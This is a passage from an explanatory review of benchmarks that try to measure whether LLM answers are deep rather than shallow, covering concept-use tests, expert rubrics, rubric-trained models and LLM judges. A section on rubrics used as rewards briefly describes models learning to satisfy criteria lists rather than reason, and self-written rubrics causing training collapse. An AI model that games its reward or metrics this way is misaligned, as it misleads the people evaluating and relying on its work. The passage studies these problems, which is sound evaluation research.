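To look for such cases, the team used definitions as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

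| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a missing section | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers, so that random guessing scores 1. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, reasonably complains that the doubling makes the results harder to read. But the post also halves the other two rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled, and this makes the models look better than they were.

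The post's more important objection is that no people took the test. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Without human results, the failure rates show that a correct definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept, but not that it is weaker evidence for models than for people. The post also objects to the psychology examples, which came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled them, but these examples may well be more ambiguous than a haiku.

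Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, and then to judge their own work in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, the models averaged 0.22. GPT-4o did worst, at 0.64, and the small reasoning model o3-mini did best, at 0.03.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this self-checking to 491 concepts and ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It reversed the scale, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Models scored 0.89 on their own examples and 0.67 on their own non-examples. GPT-4o, which had done worst in the earlier study, was close to perfect on several similar tests, so the choice of concepts and prompts must make a big difference. The paper doesn't repeat the comparison between defining and using a concept, so it can't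 show whether newer models have closed that gap.

A self-consistent model can still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models repeated more medical mistakes from a set confirmed by doctors, even after adjusting for the models' scores on a medical examination. With only ten models, some other difference between them could easily explain this. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict how often the model made mistakes about it.

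One of their twelve tests is closer to the problem of shallow answers. A model writes a correct answer with a deliberately incomplete reason, then judges that answer in a new conversation. Average agreement between the two steps was −0.08, about the level expected by chance. Leaving this test out also greatly weakened the link with medical mistakes. In triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, a typical mistake was to give broadly correct advice but leave out the warning signs that call for urgent treatment. Such an answer lacks conditions, and a model that can't reliably recognise an incomplete reason is unlikely to fix one by checking its own work.

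The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' understanding in use as "real but uneven and tied to the statistics of the training data". In one of its examples, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but 13% of the time when it was unlikely. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though the likelihood of the sentence still affects their results.

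### Bloom's levels

Many test designers have borrowed Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 scheme that teachers use to classify learning objectives. Its 2001 revision has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) defines analysing as including working out how the parts of some material relate to one another, and evaluating as judging by criteria and standards. These two levels come close to linking results and weighing evidence. But according to a 2025 analysis by Huber and Niklaus, cited in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), existing tests mostly cover remembering and understanding.

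*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical test with three levels inspired by Bloom's taxonomy. The lowest level uses ordinary multiple-choice questions. The middle level reworks the same questions so the options give less help, for example by asking whether the right answer is among them. At the top level, the model gets a real patient's history, orders examinations one at a time, and makes a diagnosis.

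| Score (%) | Multiple choice | Reworked questions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 49 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 66 | 27 |
| Four clinicians, on a sample of 100 questions | 69 | 54 | 24 |

The clinicians' scores fell about as steeply as the models', which suggests that the higher levels are simply harder. The models' scores are corrected for guessing, and the clinicians' apparently are not. With four options per question, the same correction would lower the clinicians' 69% to about 58%, so both models did better than the clinicians on multiple choice.

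Multiplication exaggerates the drop at the top level, as it does in DepthCharge. A correct diagnosis earns credit equal to the share of the examinations in the patient's record that the model ordered, so ordering two of five earns 0.4. GPT-4o made the right diagnosis 49% of the time but ordered only 32% of the recorded examinations, which reduced its score to 19%. Zhou and colleagues chose this rule because ordering too few examinations can be dangerous. But some of the examinations hospitals carry out are unnecessary, and the rule penalises a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis with fewer.

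Extra reasoning helped most at the middle level. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 beat the similar DeepSeek-V3 by 10 points on multiple choice, 23 on the reworked questions and 7 on diagnosis. More training on medical text helped at the two lower levels but not at the top level, where some specialised models did worse than the general models they were built from.

BloomAPR, a program repair test that Sheppert cites, found a similar drop. Models fixed 81% of familiar bugs, but 43% when the problem changed slightly.

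Bloom's levels don't always get harder in order. *BloomWise* (2024) prompted models to approach mathematics problems in six ways matching the levels, and "applying" generally worked best. GPT-4o mini's accuracy varied only from 79.2% to 80.7%. *EduEval* (2025) criticises the taxonomy for assuming a rigid hierarchy and proposes its own, in which the levels depend on one another.

A more serious difficulty for measuring depth is that Bloom's levels describe what someone does with knowledge, not how specialised the knowledge is. Recalling an obscure hazard ratio from VITAL is "remembering", while writing a limerick about vitamin D is "creating". A test of depth has to vary both the task and the level of specialisation. *StructEval* (2024) offers a partial example. It takes one question, identifies what it tests, retrieves documents on the subject, and writes further questions at all six levels.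 This keeps the subject fixed while the task changes, but a specialist would still need to confirm that an "evaluating" question requires a judgement and can't be answered by recalling one.

### Breaking a hard question into simpler ones

Starting with the hard question makes it easier to see why a model fails. In *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2024) built the DepthQA test from 91 hard questions on college mathematics and science. They used three levels from Webb's Depth of Knowledge, another educational scheme: recalling facts, applying procedures, and strategic thinking, such as justifying a conclusion. GPT-4 Turbo broke each hard question into up to four questions about procedures, and each of those into up to four about facts, adding 1,480 simpler questions.

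One hard question is why neural networks train faster with a function called ReLU than with two older alternatives. Answering it requires knowing what these functions do, how they differ, and how the difference affects training speed. If a model can answer questions on each of these but not the original one, it has probably failed to connect them.

GPT-4 Turbo scored every answer from 1 to 5 for factual correctness. The gap between the simpler questions and the harder one is the forward discrepancy:

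> forward discrepancy = (average score on the simpler questions − score on the harder question) / 4, or 0 if that is negative

If a model scores 5, 5, 4 and 4 on the simpler questions and 3 on the harder one, the forward discrepancy is (4.5 − 3) / 4 = 0.375. Backward discrepancy occurs when a model does well on a harder question but badly on a simpler one that the harder question builds on. Ko and colleagues averaged forward discrepancy only over cases where the model had done well on the simpler questions, and backward discrepancy only over cases where it had done well on the harder one.

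Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the eight models, averaged 3.83 on facts, 3.32 on procedures and 3.17 on the hardest questions. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, averaged 4.76, 4.75 and 4.65. Its discrepancies were also smaller, at 0.05 forward and 0.04 backward, compared with 0.18 and 0.13 for Llama 2 7B. Backward discrepancies were less common than forward ones but often larger. In Llama 3 8B, backward discrepancies affected 23% of questions and averaged 1.3 points on the five-point scale, while forward ones affected 41% and averaged 0.9.

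Backward gaps matter for any test that moves from easy questions to hard ones. Both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B could explain why a certain kind of fraction is important in describing tangles, a topic in the mathematics of knots, but not how to construct the tangle for a given number. DepthCharge would have stopped at the failed construction, so the models would never have reached the question they could answer. Backward gaps also mean that a good explanation doesn't prove a model knows the underlying details.

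Ko and colleagues then asked the models the simpler questions first, in the same conversation. This helped the smaller models on the hardest questions but made little difference to the largest models, whose scores sometimes fell slightly. To find out whether today's models benefit, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with harder questions, since a 2024 model already averaged 4.65 out of 5.

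GPT-4 Turbo wrote the simpler questions and the reference answers, and marked the results. People checked about a quarter of the test and judged 83.5% of the breakdowns fully comprehensive. Where a breakdown was not fully comprehensive, a model might miss the hard question because it lacked a fact that none of the simpler ones covered. Because the marks were for factual correctness, a true but general answer could score well.

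### A chain of questions about vitamin D

Each of these tests covers some of the five properties of depth:

| Test | Specific claims | Conditions and exceptions | Weighed evidence | Links between results | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepthCharge | Yes | Only as separate facts | No | No | No |
| Potemkin tests | No | Partly: whether a concept fits a case | No | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues' medical test | Partly: mostly recognising facts | Partly | Partly, in diagnosis | Partly, in diagnosis | No |
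| DepthQA | Yes | Partly | Partly, in questions that ask for a justification | Yes, between facts and procedures more than between studies | No |

The last column is empty because all four designs need an agreed correct answer. But specialists who disagree about an answer can still agree that the question is open and on why it is open. Zyskind's test of research questions relied on this agreement.

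A better test could therefore combine DepthCharge's increasing detail with DepthQA's fixed structure. Specialists would write one chain of questions, and every model would answer all of it. A chain on vitamin D might begin with participants' average starting level in VITAL. The next question would ask whether a trial with that starting level can show what happens when doctors treat deficiency. Another would give ViDA's monthly doses and ask what the two trials together imply about dosing schedules. The last would ask what neither trial can settle, and what kind of trial could. If a model missed the starting level, the tester would supply it to see whether the model could still use it in later answers. The tester would report results for each question separately, because a single total can't show where a model's answers stop being useful to a specialist.

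## How do expert rubrics score a long report?

In a long report, the model chooses what to discuss, rather than following a fixed chain of questions. Two good reports on the same subject may have little in common, but a rubric still allows a comparison because a marker checks both against the same list of criteria. Whether the score reflects depth depends on which criteria are on the list and how much each one counts.

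XpertBench, a collection of 1,346 professional tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, follows a fairly typical procedure. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Xpertbench*, describe how they asked lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professionals for tasks from their own work, each with a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted criteria from these, and an expert reworked them. Each criterion had to cover a single requirement, name the content wanted, and be clearly true or false of any given answer. The expert then gave it a weight from 1 to 10. At least one other expert in the field reviewed each list, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. The score is a weighted average:

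> score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

### Seven mentions and three judgements

Suppose a marker applies a ten-item rubric to the generic and specialist answers about vitamin D. Seven items ask only whether the answer mentions something, and three ask for analysis:

| Item | Generic answer | Specialist answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions confounding | Yes | Yes |
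| Mentions participants' starting levels | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the dose | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the dosing schedule | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions time spent outdoors | Yes | No |
| Mentions that trials may be too short | Yes | No |
| Mentions bone health | Yes | No |
| Says which explanation is likeliest, with a reason | No | Yes |
| Compares two trials to test an explanation | No | Yes |
| Says what the trials can't settle, and why | No | Yes |
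| **Score if every item counts equally** | **7/10 = 70%** | **7/10 = 70%** |
| **Score if analysis counts three times as much** | **7/16 = 44%** | **13/16 = 81%** |

With equal weights, the wide answer and the deep one get the same score, so the 37-point gap in the last row comes entirely from the choice of weights. If analysis counted only twice as much, the gap would be 23 points.

The number of items matters as much as the weights. Rubric writers usually try to make each item test one thing, and facts are much easier to split up than judgements. "Mentions the dose" could become one item for VITAL's dose and another for ViDA's, but "says which explanation is likeliest, with a reason" is hard to split. If the writer split all seven mentions in two, and each answer met both halves of every mention it had met before, the unweighted scores would be 82% for the generic answer and 65% for the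 specialist one. A longer, more careful rubric can therefore unintentionally reward breadth more.

### Who writes the criteria?

DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. A language model writes the criteria for each task and sets their weights, under four fixed headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. Insight gets its own score, but its share of the total varies from task to task. As *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* explains, a judge model marks both the report and a reference report that Gemini's research agent wrote in April 2025:

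> score = 100 × report's mark / (report's mark + reference's mark)

A report that matches the reference scores 50. In September 2026, Meituan tested its own system and three rivals. Its system scored 55.3, meaning its marks were roughly 23% higher than the reference's. ChatGPT's agent scored 55.0, Claude's 53.4 and Gemini's 50.2. The four systems' insight scores ranged from 50.7 to 56.5. The scoring formula gives good reports similar scores. If the judge marks out of 10 and gives the reference 8, even a perfect report scores only 56.

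DeepResearch Bench II has no reference report. Its developers extracted criteria automatically from the experts' articles and revised them by hand, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The result is 9,430 criteria for 132 tasks, or about 71 per task. Meituan's results from the same period, in per cent, were:

| System | Recall of information | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
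| LongCat (Meituan) | 46.4 | 60.7 | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| Claude | 44.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 | 48.2 |
| ChatGPT | 42.0 | 52.3 | 87.0 | 47.2 |
| Gemini | 41.8 | 51.3 | 84.8 | 46.7 |

The overall scores are close to the recall scores, which suggests that most of the criteria concern recall. Weights of about 78% for recall, 13% for analysis and 8% for presentation reproduce all four overall scores to within 0.2 points. This is an estimate from only four systems, but if it is roughly right, LongCat's 8.4-point lead on analysis adds only about 1.1 points to its total, about as much as raising recall by 1.5 points would.

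All four systems passed more of the analysis criteria than the recall criteria, but this doesn't show that they are better at analysis. A recall criterion may require one exact figure from one article, while several different arguments could satisfy an analysis criterion. Meituan's report on managing investments with AI, for example, missed requirements about Jack Treynor's work and CPPI, a method of limiting a portfolio's losses, but another specialist might have left those out too.

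*ResearchRubrics* (2025) scores responses to 101 prompts against 2,593 criteria written by experts. Two of its six categories of criteria, synthesis and implicit requirements, come close to measuring depth. Implicit requirements are things a knowledgeable reader would expect although the prompt doesn't ask for them. Some criteria have negative weights, for things a report should avoid. These reduce the points earned but leave the maximum unchanged, so if the specialist vitamin D answer made an error worth −2, its weighted score would fall from 13/16 to 11/16, or 69%. In Meituan's tests, LongCat scored 79.8% overall and 78.9% on synthesis, ahead of ChatGPT (74.2% and 69.1%), Claude (72.9% and 70.3%) and Gemini (64.9% and 60.4%).

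*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 101 items to every report. Experts derived the items from 80 existing standards for research and professional writing, and a judge model scores each item from 1 to 10. A fixed list makes scores comparable between subjects, but it can't include topic-specific requirements, such as that a report on critical points in superconductors should discuss ultrasound. An expert therefore also writes guidance for each of the 50 tasks, listing what an adequate report has to cover. This guidance brought the judge models' scores closer to experts' ratings, whereas adding the detailed items had not.

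Reports scored lower on analytical soundness, one of DEER's seven dimensions, than on structure or style. OpenAI's research agent, for example, got 5.3 for analysis, 6.5 for structure and 7.5 for format. GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no search got the highest score for analysis, 6.2. Claude Opus 4.5 also did better on analysis without search (5.7) than with it (5.1) or as a research agent (5.3). Han and colleagues suggest that using varied outside material can blur an argument. But the reports written without search scored only 1 to 2 out of 10 on the integrity of their information, so a report can score well on analysis with very little evidence behind it.

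ResearchQA takes its criteria from survey papers, in which specialists review the work in a field. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe ResearchQA's rubrics as flat lists of questions, so a score doesn't show how well a report does on analysis alone. The best small model they trained scored 73.7 on ResearchQA.

XpertBench's experts label each criterion, and "depth of analysis" is one of the labels, but the published results are broken down by profession, not by label. On a subset of 245 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 led in April 2026 with 66.2%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 64.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% in finance and 42.8% in engineering and applied science. This gap is much larger than the one between the two models, although the tasks in one field may simply be harder.

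| Test | Who wrote the criteria | Place of analysis | Top score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | A language model | One of four headings, with varying weight | 55.3, where 50 equals the reference |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Automatic extraction from experts' articles, then expert review | About 13% of the score (estimate) | 51.4% |
| ResearchRubrics | Experts | Two of six categories | 79.8% |
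| DEER | Experts | One of seven dimensions | 6.2 out of 10 for analysis |
| ResearchQA | Drawn from survey papers | Not separate | 73.7, by a small model |
| XpertBench | Models drafted, experts reworked | Labelled, but not scored separately | 66.2% |

Huang and colleagues score breadth and depth separately by arranging the criteria in a tree. For DRBench Pro, a model builds this tree from linked Wikipedia articles around a subject. Each link becomes a criterion, which a report meets by covering the relation between the two things. The breadth score weights every main branch equally. The depth score gives most weight to the branches that a report follows furthest, and reduces the credit for a distant link if the report skipped an earlier link on the same path.

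Three experts rated 72 of these reports. Their overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the tree-based scores, compared with 0.60 for a plain count of criteria. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth. Following a chain of links is only part of what depth means here, since a report could trace vitamin D from sunlight to bone to fracture trials without indicating which trial to believe.

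### Thirteen lower scores for depth

In December 2025, the OPPO team that classified agents' failures also published scores that look like strong evidence of shallowness. The scores come from its benchmark, FINDER, for which experts rewrote the DeepResearch Bench tasks in more detail and added 419 checklist items. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* gives results for 13 entries, two of which are the same system working in English and in Chinese. All 13 scored lower on depth than on comprehensiveness, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. OpenAI's o3 agent, for instance, scored 47.8 on comprehensiveness and 42.1 on depth.

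These scores come from the relative formula, again with a report by Gemini's agent as the reference. Suppose a judge gives a report 6 out of 10 for both comprehensiveness and depth, and gives the reference 7 for comprehensiveness and 8 for depth. The report scores 46 for comprehensiveness and 43 for depth, even though its marks were equal. Every entry was compared with the same references, so if those references were particularly strong on depth, they would have lowered all 13 depth scores. The pattern would also appear if the judge model applied a different standard to the references' depth than to the entries'.

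A study of investment research shows how much difference the formula can make. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, compared four research agents with professional analysts who had covered the same companies. GPT-5 marked each report from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The last two columns put the average marks into DeepResearch Bench's formula, with the analysts as the reference:

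| Report | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Relative comprehensiveness | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.09 | 3.00 | 43.4 | 44.6 |
| OpenAI | 2.00 | 2.60 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| Grok | 2.00 | 2.60 | 42.3 | 41.1 |
| Perplexity | 2.00 | 2.40 | 42.3 | 39.2 |
| Analysts at one firm | 2.73 | 3.73 | 50 | 50 |

All four agents scored higher on depth than on comprehensiveness on the plain scale. On the relative scale, the reverse was true for three of them, because the analysts' reports were so much stronger on depth. Both results are correct, but only the relative scores would support a claim that the agents are shallow.

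Meituan's newer results on DeepResearch Bench also show the opposite pattern to FINDER's. All four systems scored slightly higher on insight than on comprehensiveness, by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The systems may have improved more on insight since 2025, but the prompts were different, and the judge model may have been too. The safest conclusion from FINDER is that most systems trailed Gemini's by more on depth than on coverage.

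### Doing without experts, or reusing their work

Expert criteria are expensive, and in July 2026 Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FinResearchBench II*, tried to manage without experts writing them. They took 104 questions that people had put to a financial research service, collected reports from ten products, and had language models write 14,450 criteria based on those reports. Two filters then reduced the list:

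1. Three judge models had to give the same verdict on a criterion for each of the ten reports. This left 3,687 criteria.
2. At least one report had to meet the criterion and at least one had to fail it. This left 2,600.

The second filter removed 1,087 criteria, and every report had met 1,056 of them. Language models evidently write many criteria that are too easy. On the final list of criteria, Kimi scored highest with 58.6%, while ChatGPT scored 46.7% and Perplexity 22.2%.

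Both filters could remove criteria that test depth. When one judge model marked the same reports three times, its verdicts varied on 10.0% of the criteria about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. Small differences like this compound over ten reports. If three judges agree on 93% of reports for a criterion, it has a 48% chance of passing the filter, but if they agree on 90%, the chance falls to 35%.

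The second filter removes any criterion that all ten reports failed. A specialist would want to know about an omission that every product shares, but the filter removed only 31 criteria, probably because models that take their criteria from ten reports rarely produce one about something missing from all of them. Luan and colleagues describe their "gold" criteria as reproducible and informative, which does not prove that each one is right.

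In *RubricAtlas* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues from the same company, StepFun, reused experts' existing work instead. They had language models sort 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions into 99 types and find the questions that analysts kept asking within each type. For oil and gas producers, one such question is which verifiable strengths a firm has over its competitors, and whether they will last. It appeared in 14 of 21 reports, each about a different firm.

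The question has three parts and nine yes-or-no checks in total. A report has to name a strength and support it with figures a reader can verify, compare it with named competitors on the same measure, and say what could preserve or erode it. If the report gives an industry average instead of naming competitors, it gets nothing for the second part, even if it passes other checks in that part. This is a good way to catch shallow answers, because a report that gives an industry average seems to make a comparison but skips most of the work of comparing individual competitors.

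Each expert report covered only about half (54%) of the questions typical of its type, while ten reports together covered 96%. The superconductivity panel's list of evidence also included more than a single specialist would normally provide. When Wang and colleagues scored agents only on the questions found in a single source report, scores rose by 10.5 points and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the full ranking. Random sets of the same size gave 0.81, so having fewer questions explains some of the change. The result is still a reason for caution about DeepResearch Bench II, which takes each task's criteria from one article.

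Claude Opus 5.5 came first among ten agents with 59.5 out of 100. It scored 67.1 on questions that most expert reports address and 54.2 on those that only a minority address. The other nine agents also scored lower on the minority questions. Wang and colleagues screened the minority questions for analytical depth and gave them double weight.

Padding reports with 40% more text, either irrelevant or duplicated, did not detectably raise their scores. The increase was about one point at most, though with 30 reports the test could only rule out effects above about three points. The team didn't try adding more general statements about the subject, which is how shallow reports usually get longer.

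A high score on RubricAtlas shows that a report is complete, but the report may still be wrong. An agent could compare an oil firm with two named competitors, get both figures wrong and still pass every check in that part. Similarly, an answer on vitamin D could meet the item "compares two trials to test an explanation" by comparing VITAL with ViDA, even if it concluded that monthly doses work best, which the trials contradict.

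Wang and colleagues check for flaws in a report's argument separately from its completeness, using ten general rules on matters such as calculations and overstated claims. Their two judge models agreed far less about these flaws than about completeness, so the team left the flaws out of the score. As a result, the published score doesn't measure whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Investment research can be checked against later share prices. The analysts in Haque and colleagues' study wrote deeper reports than the agents and forecast revenue and profit more accurately. But their buy and sell recommendations were right only 53% of the time over six months, compared with 62–77% for the agents. With reports on only 25 companies, luck could explain much of that difference.

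### When the rubric becomes the reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models, because a rubric can give partial credit. If four attempts at a question meet 4, 5, 5 and 8 of ten criteria, training can favour the last one, even though none meets all ten.

Mei and colleagues have a model research each training question for relevant facts and common mistakes, then turn what it finds into criteria, such as covering at least two methods of a certain kind. The reward is the share of criteria an answer meets. After training on 1,000 examples with criteria written by GPT-5, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose from 69.9 to 73.7 on ResearchQA and from 39.4 to 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench.

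Results also depend on where the criteria come from. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learned to write a rubric for each question. Training with its rubrics as the reward led to better results on every dimension of DeepResearch Bench than training with GPT-5's rubrics or a general rubric written by people.

These are real gains, but the tests also score reports against criteria, so a model could improve partly by getting better at satisfying lists. Some of Mei and colleagues' other results suggest this. GPT-5's criteria averaged under five words each. In one case, two models ran the same searches, and the one trained on GPT-5's criteria picked out drug names and cut-off values that the one trained on wordier criteria missed. A specialist would welcome the extra details, but such short criteria can't require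 much reasoning about how the details fit together.

The number of criteria in the rubric also had an effect. Models trained on rubrics of 40–50 criteria averaged 50.6 on research and search tasks and 69.0 on expert examinations, compared with 48.7 and 72.8 for models trained on 5–8 criteria. Longer rubrics thus seem to help with coverage and hurt reasoning, though the trend isn't smooth, since models trained on 15–25 criteria did worst on both the tasks and the examinations.

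LongCat may show a similar trade-off. Meituan trained it partly on research tasks paired with rubrics, and it led on all three public benchmarks. But it scored lower than ChatGPT's agent on readability in DeepResearch Bench (50.0 against 51.5), and on communication (60.0 against 64.2) and instruction-following (66.3 against 74.5) in ResearchRubrics. Learning to cover as many criteria as possible could explain these results, but so could LongCat's use of separate agents to produce the sections of a report.

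The risk is greatest when a model writes the rubrics for its own training. Mei and colleagues had models do this in rounds, with each newly trained model writing the next set of criteria. Two or three rounds generally helped. They deliberately continued past that point with a 30-billion-parameter model to see what would go wrong. Its average score on research and search tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training collapsed in the fifth.

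A warning sign had appeared in the rewards in the third round, when the share of answers scoring zero or almost full marks jumped from 5% to 20%. By then, the model's own criteria were no longer much use for telling a better answer from a slightly worse one. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when that share exceeds both 15% and twice its value in the previous round.

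## Who can judge whether an answer is deep?

Rubrics don't remove the need for judgement, because someone still has to choose the criteria and decide whether an answer meets them. Both are hard for a reader who doesn't know the subject, because an answer doesn't show what it leaves out. A reader who has never heard that most VITAL participants already had enough vitamin D won't notice that the generic answer omits this, and may think the answer is complete. Collins's markers from outside physics had the same trouble.

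Specialists can see what an answer leaves out, but there are few of them and they work slowly. Most benchmarks therefore use an LLM judge and compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. The value of that comparison depends heavily on who those people are. Doubts about using LLM judges in expert fields go back at least to 2024, when Szymanski and colleagues studied them with dietitians and psychologists.

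### Five experts and six systems

At the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, put one of these judges through an unusually thorough check. The benchmark was the institute's own ScholarQA-CS2, which uses real questions about computer science. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each report on four qualities and averages the scores:

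- answer recall, the share of the necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of its paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

Answer recall is mostly a measure of breadth, and none of the four asks whether a report weighs its evidence.

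The team hired five experts through the freelance site Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. Four were computer scientists and the fifth was a mathematician who had labelled computer science material before. For each question, an expert read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each of the 200 comparisons. Each expert took 45–50 minutes per comparison and was paid an average of $31 an hour, so the work took around 320 hours and cost around $10,000.

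Each set of medals gives three pairs of reports, and two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. The judge agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, or 62.4% of those on which both experts agreed. Each pair had three possible verdicts (either report is better, or they tie), so guessing would usually score below 50%.

The 55.0% agreement rate probably overstates how sharply the experts disagreed, because it counts a pair of reports as a full disagreement when only one expert declared a tie. The paper reports that giving half credit in these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but even half credit for all of the remaining 45% would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9%, in which case the experts preferred opposite reports in about 17% of pairs, and their other disagreements were only over whether one report was better at all.

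### Kendall's tau

Percentages of this kind are awkward for comparing whole rankings. The study uses Kendall's tau (τ), which counts how many pairs two rankings put in the same order:

> τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a specialist ranks three reports A, B, C and a judge ranks them A, C, B. They agree on two pairs (A above B and A above C) and disagree on the third, so τ is (2 − 1) / 3 = 1/3. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. Hwang and colleagues use τ-b, which changes the denominator to allow for ties.

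Here are the final rankings of the six systems:

| System | Experts' rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (the institute's own) | 1 | 1 |
| A small model fine-tuned for the same task | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI's research agent | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Of the 15 pairs of systems, 11 are in the same order and 4 are swapped, so τ is 7/15, or 0.47. Three of the four swaps involve Elicit. Without it, nine of the ten remaining pairs are in the same order and τ rises to 0.8. The paper's own figures are a little lower, perhaps because they average two sets of questions:

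| Correlation (τ-b) between judge and experts | All comparisons | Only where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking of systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The team put all the reports into one format so that no system would benefit from its presentation, and suspects that this made Elicit's reports less readable. That is a fair reason to look at the results without Elicit. Still, a perfect 1.00 is not very impressive when it comes from only five systems, after removing the one that caused most of the problem.

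The figure for single reports matters more to someone who wants to know whether a particular answer is deep. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.25 would mean that the judge ordered five pairs in eight the same way as the expert, compared with four in eight by chance. A judge can be nearly useless for checking one answer about vitamin D but still useful for choosing a system, because errors on individual reports partly cancel out over a hundred questions.

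Replacing the judge made little difference. Six runs with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the experts on 51.5–57.1% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning agreed with them most often, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (55.0%).

### Near experts and deep experts

The experts in these comparisons got their questions at random, so someone who studies databases might have had to judge a report on robotics. Hwang and colleagues ran two smaller experiments with experts better matched to the questions. In the near-expert test, the four computer scientists each chose five questions in or near their own areas, producing 60 pairs of reports. In the deep-expert test, all five experts each wrote five new questions on a topic they knew very well, ideally from their own research, producing 75 pairs. In both tests, the experts also rated each report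 separately on the judge's four qualities.

| Judge's score for | Compared with the expert's | Near experts: agreement (τ) | Deep experts: agreement (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four qualities | Overall preference | 65.0% (0.50) | 57.3% (0.25) |
| Answer recall | Overall preference | 25.0% (0.00) | 25.3% (0.09) |
| All four qualities | Average of separate ratings | 66.7% (0.42) | 58.7% (0.33) |
| Answer recall | Rating of recall | 58.3% (0.49) | 60.0% (0.21) |
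| Answer relevance | Rating of relevance | 43.3% (0.26) | 54.7% (0.23) |
| Citation precision | Rating of citation precision | 50.0% (0.32) | 50.7% (0.27) |
| Citation recall | Rating of citation recall | 63.3% (0.59) | 53.3% (0.43) |

The paper concludes that the judge resembles a near expert more than a deep one. Better-informed readers agreed with the judge less overall, although they might have been expected to make fewer careless errors and so agree with a good judge more often. Agreement on citation recall may have dropped because people who know the literature expect more support for a claim.

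If the conclusion is right, it is a serious problem for measuring depth. A developer who validates a judge against hired graduates will find reassuringly high agreement, then use the judge to score work that only a deep expert can assess. A model trained on those scores would learn to satisfy near experts, who may be content with a well-organised account of the main points.

The evidence is thin, though. The difference between 65.0% and 57.3% is smaller than its standard error, which is about 8.4 points even if every pair counts as independent. The deep experts also had different questions, and one of them had not taken part in the near-expert test. On relevance, the judge agreed more often with the deep experts than with the near ones, although τ was slightly lower. (A tie that both sides declare counts as agreement but adds nothing to the top line of τ.)

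For the deep-expert test, the team also replaced Elicit, which they couldn't access, with a system called Falcon. Elicit had caused much of the disagreement between the judge and the experts, so removing it should have increased agreement. Agreement fell anyway, which makes the result more convincing.

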